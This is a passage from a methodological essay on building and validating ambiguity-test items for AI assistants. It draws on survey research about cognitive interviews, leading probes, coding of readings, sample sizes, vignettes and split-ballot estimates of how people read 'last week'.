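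The simulation was good at predicting which questions would get high or low answers. When Bafna and colleagues ranked the 22 questions by mean answer, the simulated and human rankings had a correlation (ρ) of 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The simulation was much worse at predicting which questions people would disagree on, with a correlation of only 0.31 for rankings by variance, a measure of how spread out the answers are. Sampling noise can't explain the low figure, because the rankings by variance from two random halves of the human respondents had a correlation of 0.92. Training the model further on earlier waves of the survey raised the 0.31 to about 0.44.

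The simulated people were also too much alike. Their answers, scaled from 0 to 1, had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for real people. Some 85 percent of simulated respondents said they walked a few times a week, compared with only 16 percent of real respondents. Every simulated respondent said they never cycled.

Even a perfect prediction of the variance in answers would not measure ambiguity, because people who all understand a question about walking in the same way may still answer differently if some of them walk more than others. Bafna and colleagues state that they did not test whether simulations can identify comprehension problems.

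In the calendar item, everyone sees the same facts, so differences in the answers are better evidence of different readings. But variance is still the wrong measure, because it depends on how far apart the answers are. On Thursday 12 March, 70 percent of people would answer three and 30 percent would answer four, which gives a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 × 1² = 0.21. If Ana had nine meetings in the past seven days instead of four, the 30 percent would answer nine and the variance would be 0.7 × 0.3 × 6² = 7.56, although nobody's reading had changed.

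An evaluator could avoid this problem by asking simulated people which days they took "last week" to mean. But if their readings are as uniform as their answers were, nearly all of them will choose the most common one, and the item will look clearer than it is. Adding more simulated people would not help, because all their readings come from the same model. Evaluators can use simulated readings to get ideas for what to ask real people, but should not count them towards the shares in the answer key.

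### When a model helps to choose its own test

Screening with a model can also distort scores if the evaluation later tests that model or a similar one, because the model's mistakes can affect which items stay in the test. This can happen even if every label in the answer key is correct.

In a hypothetical set of 200 drafts, people would read 100 in different ways and 100 in only one way, and the writer has labelled all of them correctly. Model A flags 60 of the ambiguous drafts and 10 of the clear ones. The evaluator thinks disagreement between the model and the writer is a sign of a bad item, and so discards the 50 drafts on which they disagree, leaving 60 ambiguous items and 90 clear ones.

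Model A now gets a perfect score because the evaluator has removed every item it got wrong. Model B detects 70 ambiguous drafts in the full set, slightly more than Model A, with the same number of false alarms. If Model B's mistakes are unrelated to Model A's, its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same on the smaller set.

| | Detection, all 200 drafts | False alarms, all 200 drafts | Detection, 150 kept items | False alarms, 150 kept items |
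|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 70% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

Testing the 150 remaining items on people would not reveal the problem, because the labels are correct and everyone would confirm them. The error comes from the missing items, which nobody would be looking at.

Using a separate model for screening only partly helps. Scored models that tend to make the same mistakes as the screening model will still benefit from removing the items it gets wrong, while a model that makes different mistakes will not. GPT-4 and Claude show high agreement even though they come from different companies, so their mistakes may not be independent.

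A model can also distort the list of readings in the key. If it proposes a reading that nobody holds, similar models will get credit for naming it. So the rule that at least two people must give a reading independently should apply to a model's proposals too.

### What screening may discard

A workable rule is to discard a draft during screening only for a defect that someone can confirm without knowing how people read the draft. Such defects include a calendar file that doesn't cover the dates in the question, a wrong count in the key, a duplicate of another item, and a pair of versions that differ in two ways when they should differ in one. The evaluator can check each of these against the file, and can often repair the draft instead of discarding it.

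Flags can determine which drafts go to people first and what interviewers ask about. But an expert's or a model's opinion that a draft is ambiguous or clear is not a reason to discard it, and a lack of flags is not enough to make it a control item.

When there are too many drafts to test on people, the evaluator should choose among the sound ones at random, taking some from the flagged group and some from the unflagged group. If a model has flagged 300 of 400 drafts and the budget covers 100, the evaluator could test 60 flagged drafts and 40 unflagged ones. Each tested flagged draft would then represent five drafts, and each tested unflagged draft would represent two and a half. Weighting the scores by those numbers estimates how a model being evaluated would have done on all 400.

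Testing some unflagged drafts also shows how much the screening missed. If an evaluator tests 40 of 100 unflagged drafts and people are divided on 6 of them, then about 15 of the 100 are probably ambiguous. An evaluator who tested only the flagged drafts would miss these and might use all 100 unflagged drafts as control items.

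## Interviewing people about what they took an item to mean

After screening, the evaluator has sound drafts and some guesses about how people might read them. Cognitive interviews can show whether anyone does read them in those ways. It is difficult to find out what a participant took an item to mean without suggesting a meaning.

Survey researchers usually hold these interviews to repair a question. *The Serendiptionnaire* (2026), a paper on testing a questionnaire about serendipity, calls this the reparative approach. It contrasts this with a descriptive approach, which documents how people interpret and answer a question. An evaluator needs the descriptive approach. If a third of participants take "last week" to mean the past seven days, the evaluator records that and leaves the wording alone.

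### The order of the interview

The participant answers the item, restates it in their own words, answers neutral probes, and only then sees other readings. Each step gives away more about what the interviewer is looking for, so a reading the participant reveals early is better evidence than one that appears late.

The interviewer's introduction can itself reveal too much about what the study is looking for. In Conrad and Blair's *Aspects of data quality in cognitive interviews* (2004), four experienced interviewers all told participants that the purpose was to learn about comprehension problems. Someone who hears this before the calendar item may start looking for second meanings. It would be safer to tell participants that the study is about how people use a calendar assistant, and to have them practise on an unrelated item. The University of Michigan's *Cognitive Interviewing* guidelines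 recommend preparing participants especially carefully if they don't speak English or live where surveys are unfamiliar.

The script below is for the version of the calendar item in which Ana has accepted some meetings only tentatively. The participant sees the calendar file, the question and the date, which is Thursday 12 March.

| Step | What the interviewer asks | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
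| Answer | "Imagine you typed this question this morning. What number should the assistant give you?" | The answer the person expects |
| Meetings | "Which meetings did you count?" | Whether the person overlooked a meeting |
| Paraphrase | "In your own words, what did you want to find out?" | Readings that nobody predicted |
| Dates | "What were the first and last days you had in mind, if you had any?" | The reading of "last week" |
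| Attendance | "How did you decide whether Ana attended a meeting?" | The reading of "attend" |
| Second readings | "Could someone else type this and mean something different?" | Whether the person can see the ambiguity |
| Alternatives | "Some people mean 2 to 8 March, and others mean 5 to 11 March. Would either surprise you?" | Whether other readings seem plausible |

Answering first commits the participant to a reading before anyone draws attention to it. If they ask what "last week" means, the interviewer notes the question and replies, "Whatever you would mean by it." In an ordinary survey, the interviewer might answer the question. Conrad, in *Reaction to Kristen Miller's Cognitive Interviewing*, describes a person who was asked about having more than one job last week and wondered whether babysitting for two families was one job or two. The interviewer explained that it was one job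 with two employers. Such an explanation helps a survey, but in this interview it would replace the participant's reading with the interviewer's.

The paraphrase often repeats the phrase in question ("how many meetings she had last week"), so the interviewer also asks for dates. But the paraphrase can still reveal something the script doesn't cover. For example, a participant might say the question was about how many meetings Ana had organised.

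The date probe allows for people who had no exact dates in mind. Someone who glanced at the file and saw three meetings may never have decided whether the weekend counted, and an interviewer who insists on dates will get a reading the participant has just made up.

The last two steps should never change the reading that the evaluator has already recorded.

Participants also learn from the probes. Someone who has given exact dates when probed on one item will probably think about dates on the next. To limit this, the evaluator can have people answer a short batch of items before probing any of them, and keep their answers on the screen during the probes. Participants then have to remember what they were thinking a few minutes earlier, whereas Belson's participants waited a full day.

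### Thinking aloud, scripted probes and written probes

An interviewer can also ask participants to think aloud, saying what they are thinking as they answer. Conrad and Blair trace the theory behind this method to the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who held that people can report accurately only on thoughts they have access to, such as the steps of a task they are working through. The method works well when participants count events one by one. A participant who says, "Two on Tuesday, one on Friday, and Monday is this week, so three," has largely revealed their reading without a probe. "Why" questions are less suitable, since a participant asked why they chose the calendar week may invent a reason.

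People thinking aloud don't mention what they take for granted. Someone who assumes "last week" means Monday to Sunday may just say "three". Thinking aloud can also make people do a task worse or, less often, better. On the calendar item, saying each step aloud might lead someone to notice an ambiguity they would otherwise have missed.

With scripted probes, the interviewer asks everyone the same question about the same words. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, suggest that such probes may be better at revealing when people understand a word differently from what was intended, and that thinking aloud may be better at revealing trouble with recall. The researchers who tested the Serendiptionnaire combined the two, listening first and then asking questions such as "What does 'intriguing' mean to you?" if they still couldn't tell how someone had understood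 an item. The evaluator can do the same but should ask everyone the date probe, since a participant who seems clear may mean Monday to Friday.

Written web probes can reach hundreds of people, but nobody is there to follow up a vague reply. A reply such as "the week before this one" could mean Sunday to Saturday, Monday to Sunday or Monday to Friday. A web probe should ask for something specific, for example by having people tick the days they had in mind. A plain list of dates is safer than a calendar grid, because a grid whose rows start on Monday suggests a week that starts on Monday. The probe should be on a separate page that doesn't let people go back and change their earlier answer.

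### Disagreement about what an interview shows

Conrad and Blair measured how often two people who listen to the same interview disagree about whether the participant had a problem with a question. Eight interviewers each interviewed five people, using a questionnaire of 49 questions on topics such as nutrition and health care. Four had more than five years' experience and worked in their usual way. The other four were less experienced and had two days' training in a method called conditional probing, in which they probed only if the participant showed signs of trouble, such as a long silence. Four coders then listened to recordings of all 40 interviews and marked the problems they heard.

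Interviewers and coders had low agreement on whether there was a problem, with an average kappa of 0.31 (0.38 for the conditional interviews and 0.24 for the usual kind). The coders agreed with one another no better than they did with the interviewers. At least one coder found a problem 0.42 times per question, but at least two found the same problem only 0.09 times per question, and at least three did so 0.02 times.

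Some of the disagreement seems to come from the probes. In 36 percent of their probes, the experienced interviewers asked what a particular term meant when the participant had shown no sign of misunderstanding it, compared with 5 percent in the conditional group. In an exchange from Conrad's slides, a participant said that AIDS was an extremely serious threat to a person's health. When asked what the question meant, the participant said they were "kind of confused" and began to talk about age and general health. They may have been confused from the start, or the probe may have confused them.

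Conrad and Blair (2009), in *Sources of Error in Cognitive Interviews*, report that this kind of probing misled the interviewers themselves. When interviewers probed beyond what a participant had said, they tended to believe the participant had experienced a problem, even though most judges who listened did not think so. The judges were more consistent about the interviews as a whole, and largely agreed on which questions most needed repair.

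The 2004 comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to the method, because the two groups of interviewers also differed in experience. It also has no independent record of which problems were real, so the conditional interviewers, who reported fewer problems, may have missed some real ones.

An evaluator who labels an item ambiguous whenever one analyst hears a problem will probably produce many false labels. Requiring two analysts to agree would remove most of them, along with some real ambiguities. Conditional probing, where interviewers probe only after a participant shows signs of trouble, would not be enough on its own, because people who silently assume one reading show no such signs. It would be better for analysts to code which reading each participant had, instead of whether there was a problem. Confusion that appears only after a probe is not evidence of a second reading.

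Researchers disagree about how freely interviewers should probe. In Conrad's account, Kristen Miller wants them to ask whatever is needed to fill gaps in a participant's story, and thinks analysts can remove the interviewer's influence afterwards. Conrad doubts this, because a transcript may not show that a probe steered someone towards a topic. Miller's approach seems useful for discovering readings, since a free conversation can turn up some that a script would miss. Conrad's objection is more persuasive when the aim is to count readings, because the shares of participants with each reading are comparable only if everyone has had the same chance to reveal one.

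### Probes that suggest a reading

Asking people whether they had a particular reading in mind is riskier still. Conrad, Davis and colleagues tested this in *Probing in Cognitive Interviews Can Promote Acquiescence* (2025), while pretesting a questionnaire on Latino health in the United States. They wrote a leading probe and a neutral probe for each of 45 questions. One question asked how important it was that people are judged by their own actions rather than their families'. The neutral probe was "who were you picturing doing the judging?" The leading probe asked whether the participant had thought primarily about the judgments of strangers, which the researchers considered an unlikely reading. They randomly assigned people to one kind of probe and analysed 41 interviews with leading probes and 26 with neutral ones.

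| Response | Leading probes | Neutral probes |
|---|---|---|
| Gave only the unlikely reading | 38.6% | 9.6% |
| Gave the unlikely reading and another | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| Gave a different reading | 13.3% | 74.1% |
| Just said no | 41.6% | Not applicable |

People accepted the unlikely reading, alone or with another, in response to 45.2 percent of the leading probes, but volunteered it in response to only 22.8 percent of the neutral ones. Most people who said no to a leading probe didn't say what they had thought instead, so the leading probes also revealed less about how people had actually read the item. People without a bachelor's degree agreed with 53 percent of the leading probes, and those with one agreed with 31 percent. The two groups differed little on the neutral probes.

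Some of the extra agreement may have been honest. Someone who pictured "people in general" could reasonably say yes when asked about strangers, yet a coder would have counted "people in general" as a different reading if the person had volunteered it. Conrad and colleagues also considered whether people given neutral probes had forgotten the unlikely reading, but thought this improbable because the probe came so soon after the question. The study has no record of who conducted which interviews, so differences between interviewers may also have contributed.

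Even so, leading probes could easily make a control item look ambiguous. Suppose everyone takes an item to mean Monday to Sunday, and the interviewer asks, "Did you mean the past seven days?" If 22 percent of people wrongly said yes, about the size of the gap in the study, the evaluator would record a reading divergence of 1 − 0.78² − 0.22² = 0.34, even though everyone read the item the same way. The rate is probably lower for dates than for opinions about families, because people can check the dates against the meetings they counted. But even 5 percent would give a divergence of about 0.10. The errors would also be more common among people with less education, so an evaluator might wrongly conclude that they read the item differently.

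Conrad and colleagues accept a direct question when it confirms something the participant has already said or implied. If someone says "the last seven days", the interviewer could ask, "Does that include today?" An open question such as "Which day does that start on?" gets the same information with less risk of suggesting an answer.

### Turning transcripts into readings

The evaluator writes a codebook before the coders start. For "last week", it could contain these codes.

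| Code | Dates the person had in mind | Ana's meetings, if all accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Sunday | 2 to 8 March | 3 |
| Monday to Friday | 2 to 6 March | 3 |
| Sunday to Saturday | 1 to 7 March | 3 |
| Past seven days, ending yesterday | 5 to 11 March | 4 |
| Past seven days, ending today | 6 to 12 March | 4 |
| Other | Any other dates | Depends on the dates |
| Torn | Two or more of the above | Depends on the readings |
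| Unclear | Too little evidence to choose | Unknown |

"Attend" needs its own set of codes, because how a person reads "last week" doesn't determine how they read "attend". The codes for "last week" are deliberately narrow so that an evaluator can later merge the two kinds of seven-day period without going back to the transcripts. Splitting a broad code would mean coding everything again.

Two coders independently read only the part of each transcript before the interviewer asks about second readings. They don't know whether the writer meant the item to be ambiguous. They apply the following rules to each participant.

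1. If the participant gave dates, use those dates. If the number of meetings doesn't match them, note a counting error.
2. If the participant gave no dates, use the meetings they counted, but only if these fit a single code. Counting Monday 9 March rules out the calendar week but doesn't show whether the seven days end today or yesterday.
3. If the participant had two readings in mind before seeing any alternatives, code them as torn, and split their vote equally between the readings.
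4. If more than one code still fits, mark the response unclear and list the codes that fit. Don't choose the most common one.

The evaluator calculates agreement before the coders discuss anything. The coders then go through their differences and mark any response they still can't agree on as "unclear". If codes are later merged and only one code then fits an unclear response, the evaluator can assign that code to it.

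This kind of coding can be reliable. Conrad and colleagues had two coders classify each answer to a probe by whether it accepted the suggested reading, gave a different one, or did both. Their kappa was 0.83 before they reconciled their differences, far above the 0.31 for judging whether there was a problem. The two studies used different questions and coders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but deciding what somebody meant seems easier than deciding whether they struggled.

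The evaluator should report how much the unclear responses could affect the grade. Suppose that 27 of 50 people mean Monday to Sunday, 14 mean the past seven days, 4 mean Monday to Friday, and 5 give unclear responses. Leaving out the unclear responses gives a reading divergence of 0.54. The divergence would be 0.51 if all five meant Monday to Sunday, and 0.60 if all five meant Monday to Friday. Unclear responses matter more for a possible control item. If 45 people give the same reading and 5 are unclear, up to 10 percent may read the item differently, so the evaluator should ask more people before using it as a control.

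### Interviews conducted by chatbots

Researchers have begun to use chatbots for these interviews because skilled interviewers are expensive. Hinck and colleagues first formally set out the assumptions about interpretation that underlie every survey question. They then tuned a chatbot to discuss a question's meaning with each respondent and summarised the interpretations in the transcripts. When they applied this procedure to some of the most common survey questions, they found large gaps between what researchers intended and what respondents understood.

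*Automated Cognitive Debriefing* (Hinck, Ilavarasan and colleagues, 2024), a poster on an earlier version of the tool, covers one question, which asks Americans whether they think of themselves as a Republican, a Democrat, an independent or something else. The researchers treat it as a question about identity. They ran it with 211 people and analysed the transcripts partly with language models and partly by hand. They found 175 references to beliefs, including one from a person who wrote, "I think you wanted to know what type of political beliefs I hold," and 84 to behaviour, such as voting or registering with a party. People also differed on what "independent" meant. One person used it for picking the best principles from several parties, while another used it only to reject the two main parties and preferred "Conservative" when that was an option.

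These figures are counts of references, and one talkative respondent might account for several, so they can't serve as shares of people in an answer key. Some references to beliefs may also explain how a person chose an answer rather than what they thought the question meant. For example, someone who understands that the question is about identity could still say, "I'm a Democrat because I agree with their policies." An evaluator using a chatbot would need to probe for meaning and code one reading per person.

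The poster recommends rewriting a question if it has only a few interpretations and splitting it into several if it has many. An evaluator would instead keep the question as it is and use the interpretations as a first list of readings.

A chatbot's follow-up questions can influence people, as a human interviewer's can. Ohio State University's *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions* describes an experiment with 2,243 US adults, some of whom discussed immigration or tariffs with a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions. Those who did gave more detailed answers, but explaining their reasoning also seemed to polarise their opinions slightly. People's reading of a date phrase may change less easily than their political opinions, but it is still sensible to take the reading from the first reply to the date probe and treat later replies as explanation.

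A chatbot that improvises may also ask leading questions. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) had assistants impersonate respondents who behaved unusually, and checked the chatbot's behaviour against a list of things it shouldn't do. An evaluator could add "names a reading before the participant does" to that list. In the same study, two trained researchers also coded interviews to check the machine's coding. This check is especially important for ambiguity evaluations, because a language model that groups the replies may merge two readings it doesn't recognise as different.

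### How many people to ask

The number of people needed depends on whether the evaluator wants to discover a reading or estimate how common it is. For discovery, Blair and Conrad provide a simple formula. Let π be the share of people who hold a reading, and d the probability that an interview reveals it when the participant holds it. One interview then reveals the reading with probability πd and fails to reveal it with probability 1 − πd. If the interviews are independent, the probability that all n of them fail is (1 − πd)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the reading at least once is therefore

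1 − (1 − πd)ⁿ.

Suppose 10 percent of people hold a reading and an interview with one of them reveals it 70 percent of the time, so πd = 0.07. The table also gives the chance of seeing the reading at least twice, because the evaluator may count a reading only if two people give it independently.

| Interviews | Chance of seeing the reading at least once | Chance of seeing it at least twice |
|---|---|---|
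| 10 | 52% | 15% |
| 20 | 77% | 41% |
| 30 | 89% | 63% |
| 42 | 95% | 80% |
| 66 | 99% | 95% |

Ten interviews give only slightly more than a 50 percent chance of finding a reading that one person in ten holds. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 42 interviews, or 66 to find the reading at least twice.

The value of d is an assumption. Blair and Conrad point out that researchers can't measure prevalence and detection separately, so they tried values of d from 0.4 to 0.9. Over that range, the number of interviews needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing the reading at least once falls from 74 to 32. A probe that asks directly for dates should have a high d for "last week", but it would reveal almost nothing about "attend". The formula also assumes a random sample and independent interviews. If an interviewer comes to expect certain readings and stops listening for others, each further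 interview adds less than the formula implies.

Blair and Conrad also tested the effect of sample size with real interviews. They put deliberate flaws into 60 survey questions and had ten interviewers conduct 90 interviews, in which coders identified 210 distinct problems. They then drew repeated random samples of various sizes from the 90. On average, only 47 of the problems, less than a quarter, appeared in samples of five interviews. Finding half of them took 20 interviews, and finding 80 percent took 50. Small samples contained a larger proportion of the serious problems than of the minor ones, but even with 25 interviews, about a fifth of the serious problems were more likely to be missed than found.

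These results probably exaggerate how many interviews an evaluator needs. The two coders worked together, so nobody measured whether they would have agreed independently. Given how little the coders agreed in the 2004 study, some problems that appeared in only one or two interviews may not have been real, and finding all of those takes a very large sample. But the 90 interviews may also have missed some real problems, which would make small samples look better than they are. The general pattern is still believable because the formula also predicts that small samples will miss uncommon readings.

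Estimating a share takes more people. The 95 percent margin of error for a share p is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). If 30 percent of people mean the past seven days, the margin is about 13 percentage points with 50 people, 9 with 100 and 6 with 200. For the calendar item, whose readings split 60/30/10, the margin on the reading divergence of 0.54 is about 0.10 with 50 people and 0.05 with 200. These margins cover only chance variation in a random sample, not the error from using a panel of volunteers who differ from the assistant's users.

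Control items need large samples too, because the evaluator is trying to show that other readings are rare. If 20 people all give the same reading, as many as 14 percent of the population could hold another one, at 95 percent confidence. With 60 people the limit is 5 percent, and with 100 it is 3 percent. If one of the 60 people gives another reading, the limit rises to about 8 percent. These limits assume that the probe always reveals a different reading. The evaluator should decide in advance how many exceptions a control item may have, since a few people in any large web sample will answer carelessly.

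### Interviews first, then many short responses

The evaluator can hold a few interviews to find the different readings of an item, then use web probes, which collect short written responses, to count how many people took each one. Using long interviews for counting would be wasteful, and web probes alone would miss any phrase that nobody thought was ambiguous.

Suppose an evaluator has 20 item families with four versions each. In the first stage, the evaluator interviews 40 people about ten families each, using the version of each family that the writer expects to be most ambiguous. That gives 20 interviews per family and, on the earlier assumptions, a 77 percent chance of finding a reading that 10 percent of people hold. The interviews also show which words need a probe in the written version.

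In the second stage, 100 new people respond to each of the 80 versions, giving 8,000 responses. This takes 800 people if each person answers ten items, each from a different family. They answer the item first, then on the next page tick the dates they had in mind or answer a short question about the phrase.

Replacing the written probes with a list of the readings from the interviews would remove the need for coding, but a list may lead people to choose a reading they hadn't thought of. The evaluator can test this on a few items by randomly giving half the people the list and half the open probe. If the share of people giving each reading is similar in both groups, the list is probably safe for items of that kind.

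The second stage can also find readings that the interviews missed. With 100 people, there is an 87 percent chance that at least two will reveal a reading that 5 percent of people hold, even if the probe works only 70 percent of the time. When a new reading appears, the coders add it to the codebook and go back through the responses they marked as "other" or "unclear". If the new reading involves a phrase that the probe didn't ask about, the evaluator has to add a probe and collect new responses for that item, because the existing ones can't show how many people share the reading.

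## Testing whether different readings change the answers

Interviews and web probes depend on what people say they had in mind. An evaluator can also infer people's readings by controlling the facts or the wording and looking at how they answer. People don't have to describe their reading, so there is no probe that could suggest one to them. These tests also show whether an ambiguity affects people's answers.

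### Vignettes with known facts

Because the facts in a vignette are fixed, the evaluator knows the correct answer under each reading. Some of the vignettes need facts that make the correct answer depend on the reading. Tourangeau and colleagues wrote two definitions for a term and built vignettes that fitted only one of them, only the other, both or neither. To do the same for "last week", an evaluator could write four calendars, each with a single meeting for Ana, and pair each with the question "Did Ana attend a meeting last week?", asked on Thursday 12 March.

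| Ana's only meeting | Previous Monday to Sunday | Past seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 3 March | Yes | No |
| Monday 9 March | No | Yes |
| Friday 6 March | Yes | Yes |
| Monday 23 February | No | No |

The correct answer for each of the first two calendars depends on how a person reads the question. The other two mainly catch careless answers, but they can also reveal a reading that nobody predicted. For instance, if a noticeable minority say no to Friday 6 March, they may take "last week" to mean 7 to 14 days ago. As with the versions of an item family, each person should see only one calendar.

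*Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004) tested 12 questions from US government surveys in this way. The researchers used the official definitions to write plain and complicated scenarios for each question. For a question about buying "household furniture", the plain scenario was a receipt for an end table and the complicated one was for a floor lamp, which the definition excludes. The definition for "How many people live in this house?" excludes anyone living away at college, whom a family might well include.

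In telephone interviews, 109 people each answered six questions about plain scenarios and six about complicated ones. The 55 interviewers couldn't see the scenarios. Some conducted standardised interviews, in which they read out the question and left the respondent to interpret it. Others had varying amounts of freedom to explain the official definition. In the freest style, called conversational interviewing, they explained it in their own words whenever they thought the respondent needed it.

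Answers about the plain scenarios were almost always correct in every style. The table shows the results for the complicated scenarios, with percentages from Conrad and Schober's *Promoting Uniform Question Understanding in Today’s and Tomorrow’s Surveys*.

| What interviewers could do | Correct answers, complicated scenarios | Median length of interview |
|---|---|---|
| Explain nothing (standardised) | 28% | 3.4 minutes |
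| Read out the definition if asked | 59% | 7.8 minutes |
| Paraphrase the definition if asked | 55% | 7.4 minutes |
| Read out the definition whenever it seemed useful | 66% | 7.6 minutes |
| Paraphrase it whenever it seemed useful (conversational) | 87% | 11.5 minutes |

Carelessness can't explain the 28 percent, because the same people did well on the plain scenarios. The improvement with explanations suggests that the problem was what the words meant. But Schober and colleagues chose the complicated scenarios to bring out ambiguities, so the figure doesn't measure how often people misunderstand these questions in ordinary life. "Correct" also means only that an answer matched the government's definition. An evaluator has no official definition of "last week", so they would record how the answers divide.

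Two people who share a reading can still answer differently about the same facts, because they may be unsure whether the facts fit it. In a study by Tourangeau and colleagues, people given an everyday definition of "residence" correctly classified 85 percent of the vignettes that met three of its criteria, but only 60 percent of those that met one. To avoid mistaking this uncertainty for a second reading, the evaluator should choose facts that lie well inside one reading and well outside the other. For example, Tuesday 3 March is a better choice than Thursday 5 March, because 5 March is exactly a week before the request.

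Changing the facts in a vignette also changes the context. For example, someone who sees a calendar whose only meeting is on Monday 9 March may stretch "last week" to include it. Vignettes can show that a reading exists, but the shares in the answer key should come from people who saw the item's own file.

### Asking again with a definition

A researcher who doesn't know the true answers can ask people a question, give them a definition, and ask again. If someone's answer changes, they may have understood the question differently the first time. Some answers change anyway, so a comparison group has to answer twice without the definition.

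Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, included such a group. They interviewed 227 Americans twice, about a week apart, asking the same ten questions about housing and purchases. The first interview was always standardised. The second was standardised for 118 people and conversational for the other 109.

In the second interview, 11.0 percent of answers changed in the standardised group and 21.8 percent in the conversational group. The explanations therefore seem to have changed about one answer in nine. People who reported a purchase also had to list what they had bought. In the first interview, 57 percent of the listed purchases fitted the official definitions. In the second, the share was still 57 percent in the standardised group but 95 percent in the conversational group. One person first reported five people at home, including a sister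 at college, and changed this to four when the second interviewer said not to count people who were away at school.

The conversational interviewers also warned people that official definitions might differ from their own and encouraged them to ask for help. The study can't separate the effect of this warning from that of the explanations. Either way, the changes were mostly towards the official meaning, which random inconsistency would not produce.

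The purchases also showed which parts of a definition people had misunderstood. For "moving expenses", 68 of the 139 misunderstandings mostly involved people counting their own travel costs, such as petrol and meals, and another 62 involved people who had moved themselves, for example in a rented truck. The misunderstandings of "household furniture" were spread over 23 of the 26 parts of its definition. An evaluator could write a short codebook for "moving expenses" but would have trouble listing every reading of "household furniture".

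In the 2018 study by Schober, Suessbrick and Conrad, 131 people were interviewed about their tobacco use. They then reported what terms such as "smoking" and "every day" had meant to them, and answered the survey again with standard definitions. Twelve percent changed their answer about whether they had smoked 100 cigarettes in their lives. Some might have changed it even without definitions, but people are probably less likely to change an answer about a lifelong habit within one session than an answer about a year's purchases after a week.

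An earlier account of the research that Conrad and Schober summarise covers 125 people. Some had counted marijuana, pipes or cigars as cigarettes, and others had left out cigarettes they had only puffed on or hadn't bought themselves. People's understanding differed from the researchers' on at least one point 59 percent of the time, but their answers were unreliable in only 45 percent of those cases. The 59 percent may be too high, because people chose from a list of possible meanings and may have picked some they hadn't thought of before. Even so, many differences in meaning had no effect on the answer.

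Defining a term doesn't always work. Schober and his co-authors found that some attempts to clarify a term during the interview failed, and a few seemed to make understanding worse. In CDC's *Smoking and Tobacco Use*, a section of a US health questionnaire, people look at a card listing products to include and exclude before they answer the 100-cigarettes question. The list should settle whether cigars count, but it probably can't settle whether a few puffs do.

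Researchers can sometimes check an answer against the facts. *Validity of Internet-Based Longitudinal Study Data* describes an online study of dogs whose owners had answered "Does anybody in the household smoke?" When researchers visited, they found that 4 of the 37 households recorded as non-smoking included smokers. Those owners said they only smoked outside, so they may have thought the question was about smoking inside the house. Four households are very few, and some owners may instead have been reluctant to admit to smoking.

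An evaluator can already work out Ana's meetings from her calendar, so re-asking adds less for that item, but it can still confirm how a respondent read the question. Someone who answers "three" and then "four" after being told that "last week" means 5 to 11 March was probably not using those dates the first time. The re-asked question has to come last because it gives the reading away.

### Estimating reading shares from a split ballot

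In a split-ballot experiment, one random group gets the original item and each of the other groups gets a version that spells out one reading, so no one is told two meanings. The evaluator then works out which mixture of readings would produce the answers to the original.

Suppose the original is the question about smoking in the household. One version asks whether anybody who lives there smokes inside the house, and 20 percent say yes. Another asks whether anybody who lives there smokes at all, indoors or outdoors, and 60 percent say yes. For the original, it is 32 percent. (These figures are invented.) If a share s of people read the original in the second way, then

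0.20(1 − s) + 0.60s = 0.32,

so s = (0.32 − 0.20)/(0.60 − 0.20) = 0.30. The second reading has a share of 30 percent, and the first has 70 percent. In general, if the explicit versions produce "yes" from shares a and b, and the original from share m, the second reading's share is (m − a)/(b − a).

This calculation assumes that people's readings are unrelated to the facts they are reporting. That could easily be wrong here, because people who smoke only outside may prefer the reading that lets them say no. Suppose everyone who would say yes to the first version would also say yes to the second. Then 40 percent of people would give different answers to the two versions. The original produced 12 percentage points more "yes" answers than the first version, and these must come from that 40 percent, so 30 percent of that group hold the second reading. We can't tell from the answers how the other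 60 percent read the question. The second reading's overall share could therefore be anywhere from 12 percent, if none of them held it, to 72 percent, if all of them did.

The formula also assumes that there are only two readings, since a third would leave two unknown shares, which one percentage can't determine. It further assumes that the explicit wording changes only how people read the question. A longer question might, for instance, also remind someone of a relative who smokes in the garden.

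People also have to follow the added wording, and they often don't. In a web survey by Tourangeau and colleagues, people given a technical definition of "disability" classified only 58.6 percent of vignettes correctly, compared with 83.1 percent for people given an everyday definition. Those given the technical definition seemed to fall back on the ordinary meaning. Spiegelman and Conrad (2025), in *Improving Understanding of Survey Questions with Multimodal Clarification*, tested several formats for definitions with 1,014 people online. Definitions brought answers closer to the intended meaning, but people stayed on the page long enough to read a dense written definition only 29 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for a shorter version with bullet points.

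In the smoking example, suppose a third of the people who got the second version ignored the added words and answered as if they had got the original. About 51 percent of that group would then say yes, instead of 60 percent, and the estimated share would rise from 30 to 39 percent. If people ignored the wording of both versions equally often, the errors would cancel and the estimate would stay at 30 percent. But people seem more likely to ignore an unusual definition than a familiar one. Putting the meaning into the question itself, as the dated version of the calendar item does, makes it harder to miss.

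Some failures are visible in the results. If 70 percent answered "yes" to the original version, outside the range of the two explicit versions, either the sample was too small or one of the assumptions was wrong. If the explicit versions gave almost the same percentage, the formula would divide by a number close to zero and the estimate would be useless. The percentages can be this close even when the reading changes many people's answers, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In Conrad and Schober's conversational group, 31 answers about purchases changed to yes and 59 changed to no. Comparing totals would have shown a net change of only 28, although 90 answers had changed.

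The estimates are also imprecise. With 100 people in each of the three groups, the 95 percent margin of error for the smoking example is about 28 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 9 points would take about 1,000 people per group. An evaluator could get the same 9-point margin by asking 100 people directly which reading they had.

The method works much better when everyone sees the same facts, because differences in people's lives then can't affect the correct answer. For the item about Ana's calendar, one group could get the dates 2 to 8 March, another 5 to 11 March, and a third "last week". The versions with dates measure how often people miscount. Suppose 4 percent of the first group answer "four" by mistake, 94 percent of the second group do so correctly, and 31 percent of the third group give that answer. The estimated share of people who read "last week" as the past seven days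 is then (0.31 − 0.04)/(0.94 − 0.04) = 0.30. With 100 people per group, the margin of error is about 11 points.

This estimate combines the Monday to Sunday and Monday to Friday readings, because both give three meetings. If Ana also had a meeting on Saturday 7 March, the count would be four for Monday to Sunday, three for Monday to Friday and five for the past seven days. But adding that meeting would change the context, and might make people more likely to include the weekend.

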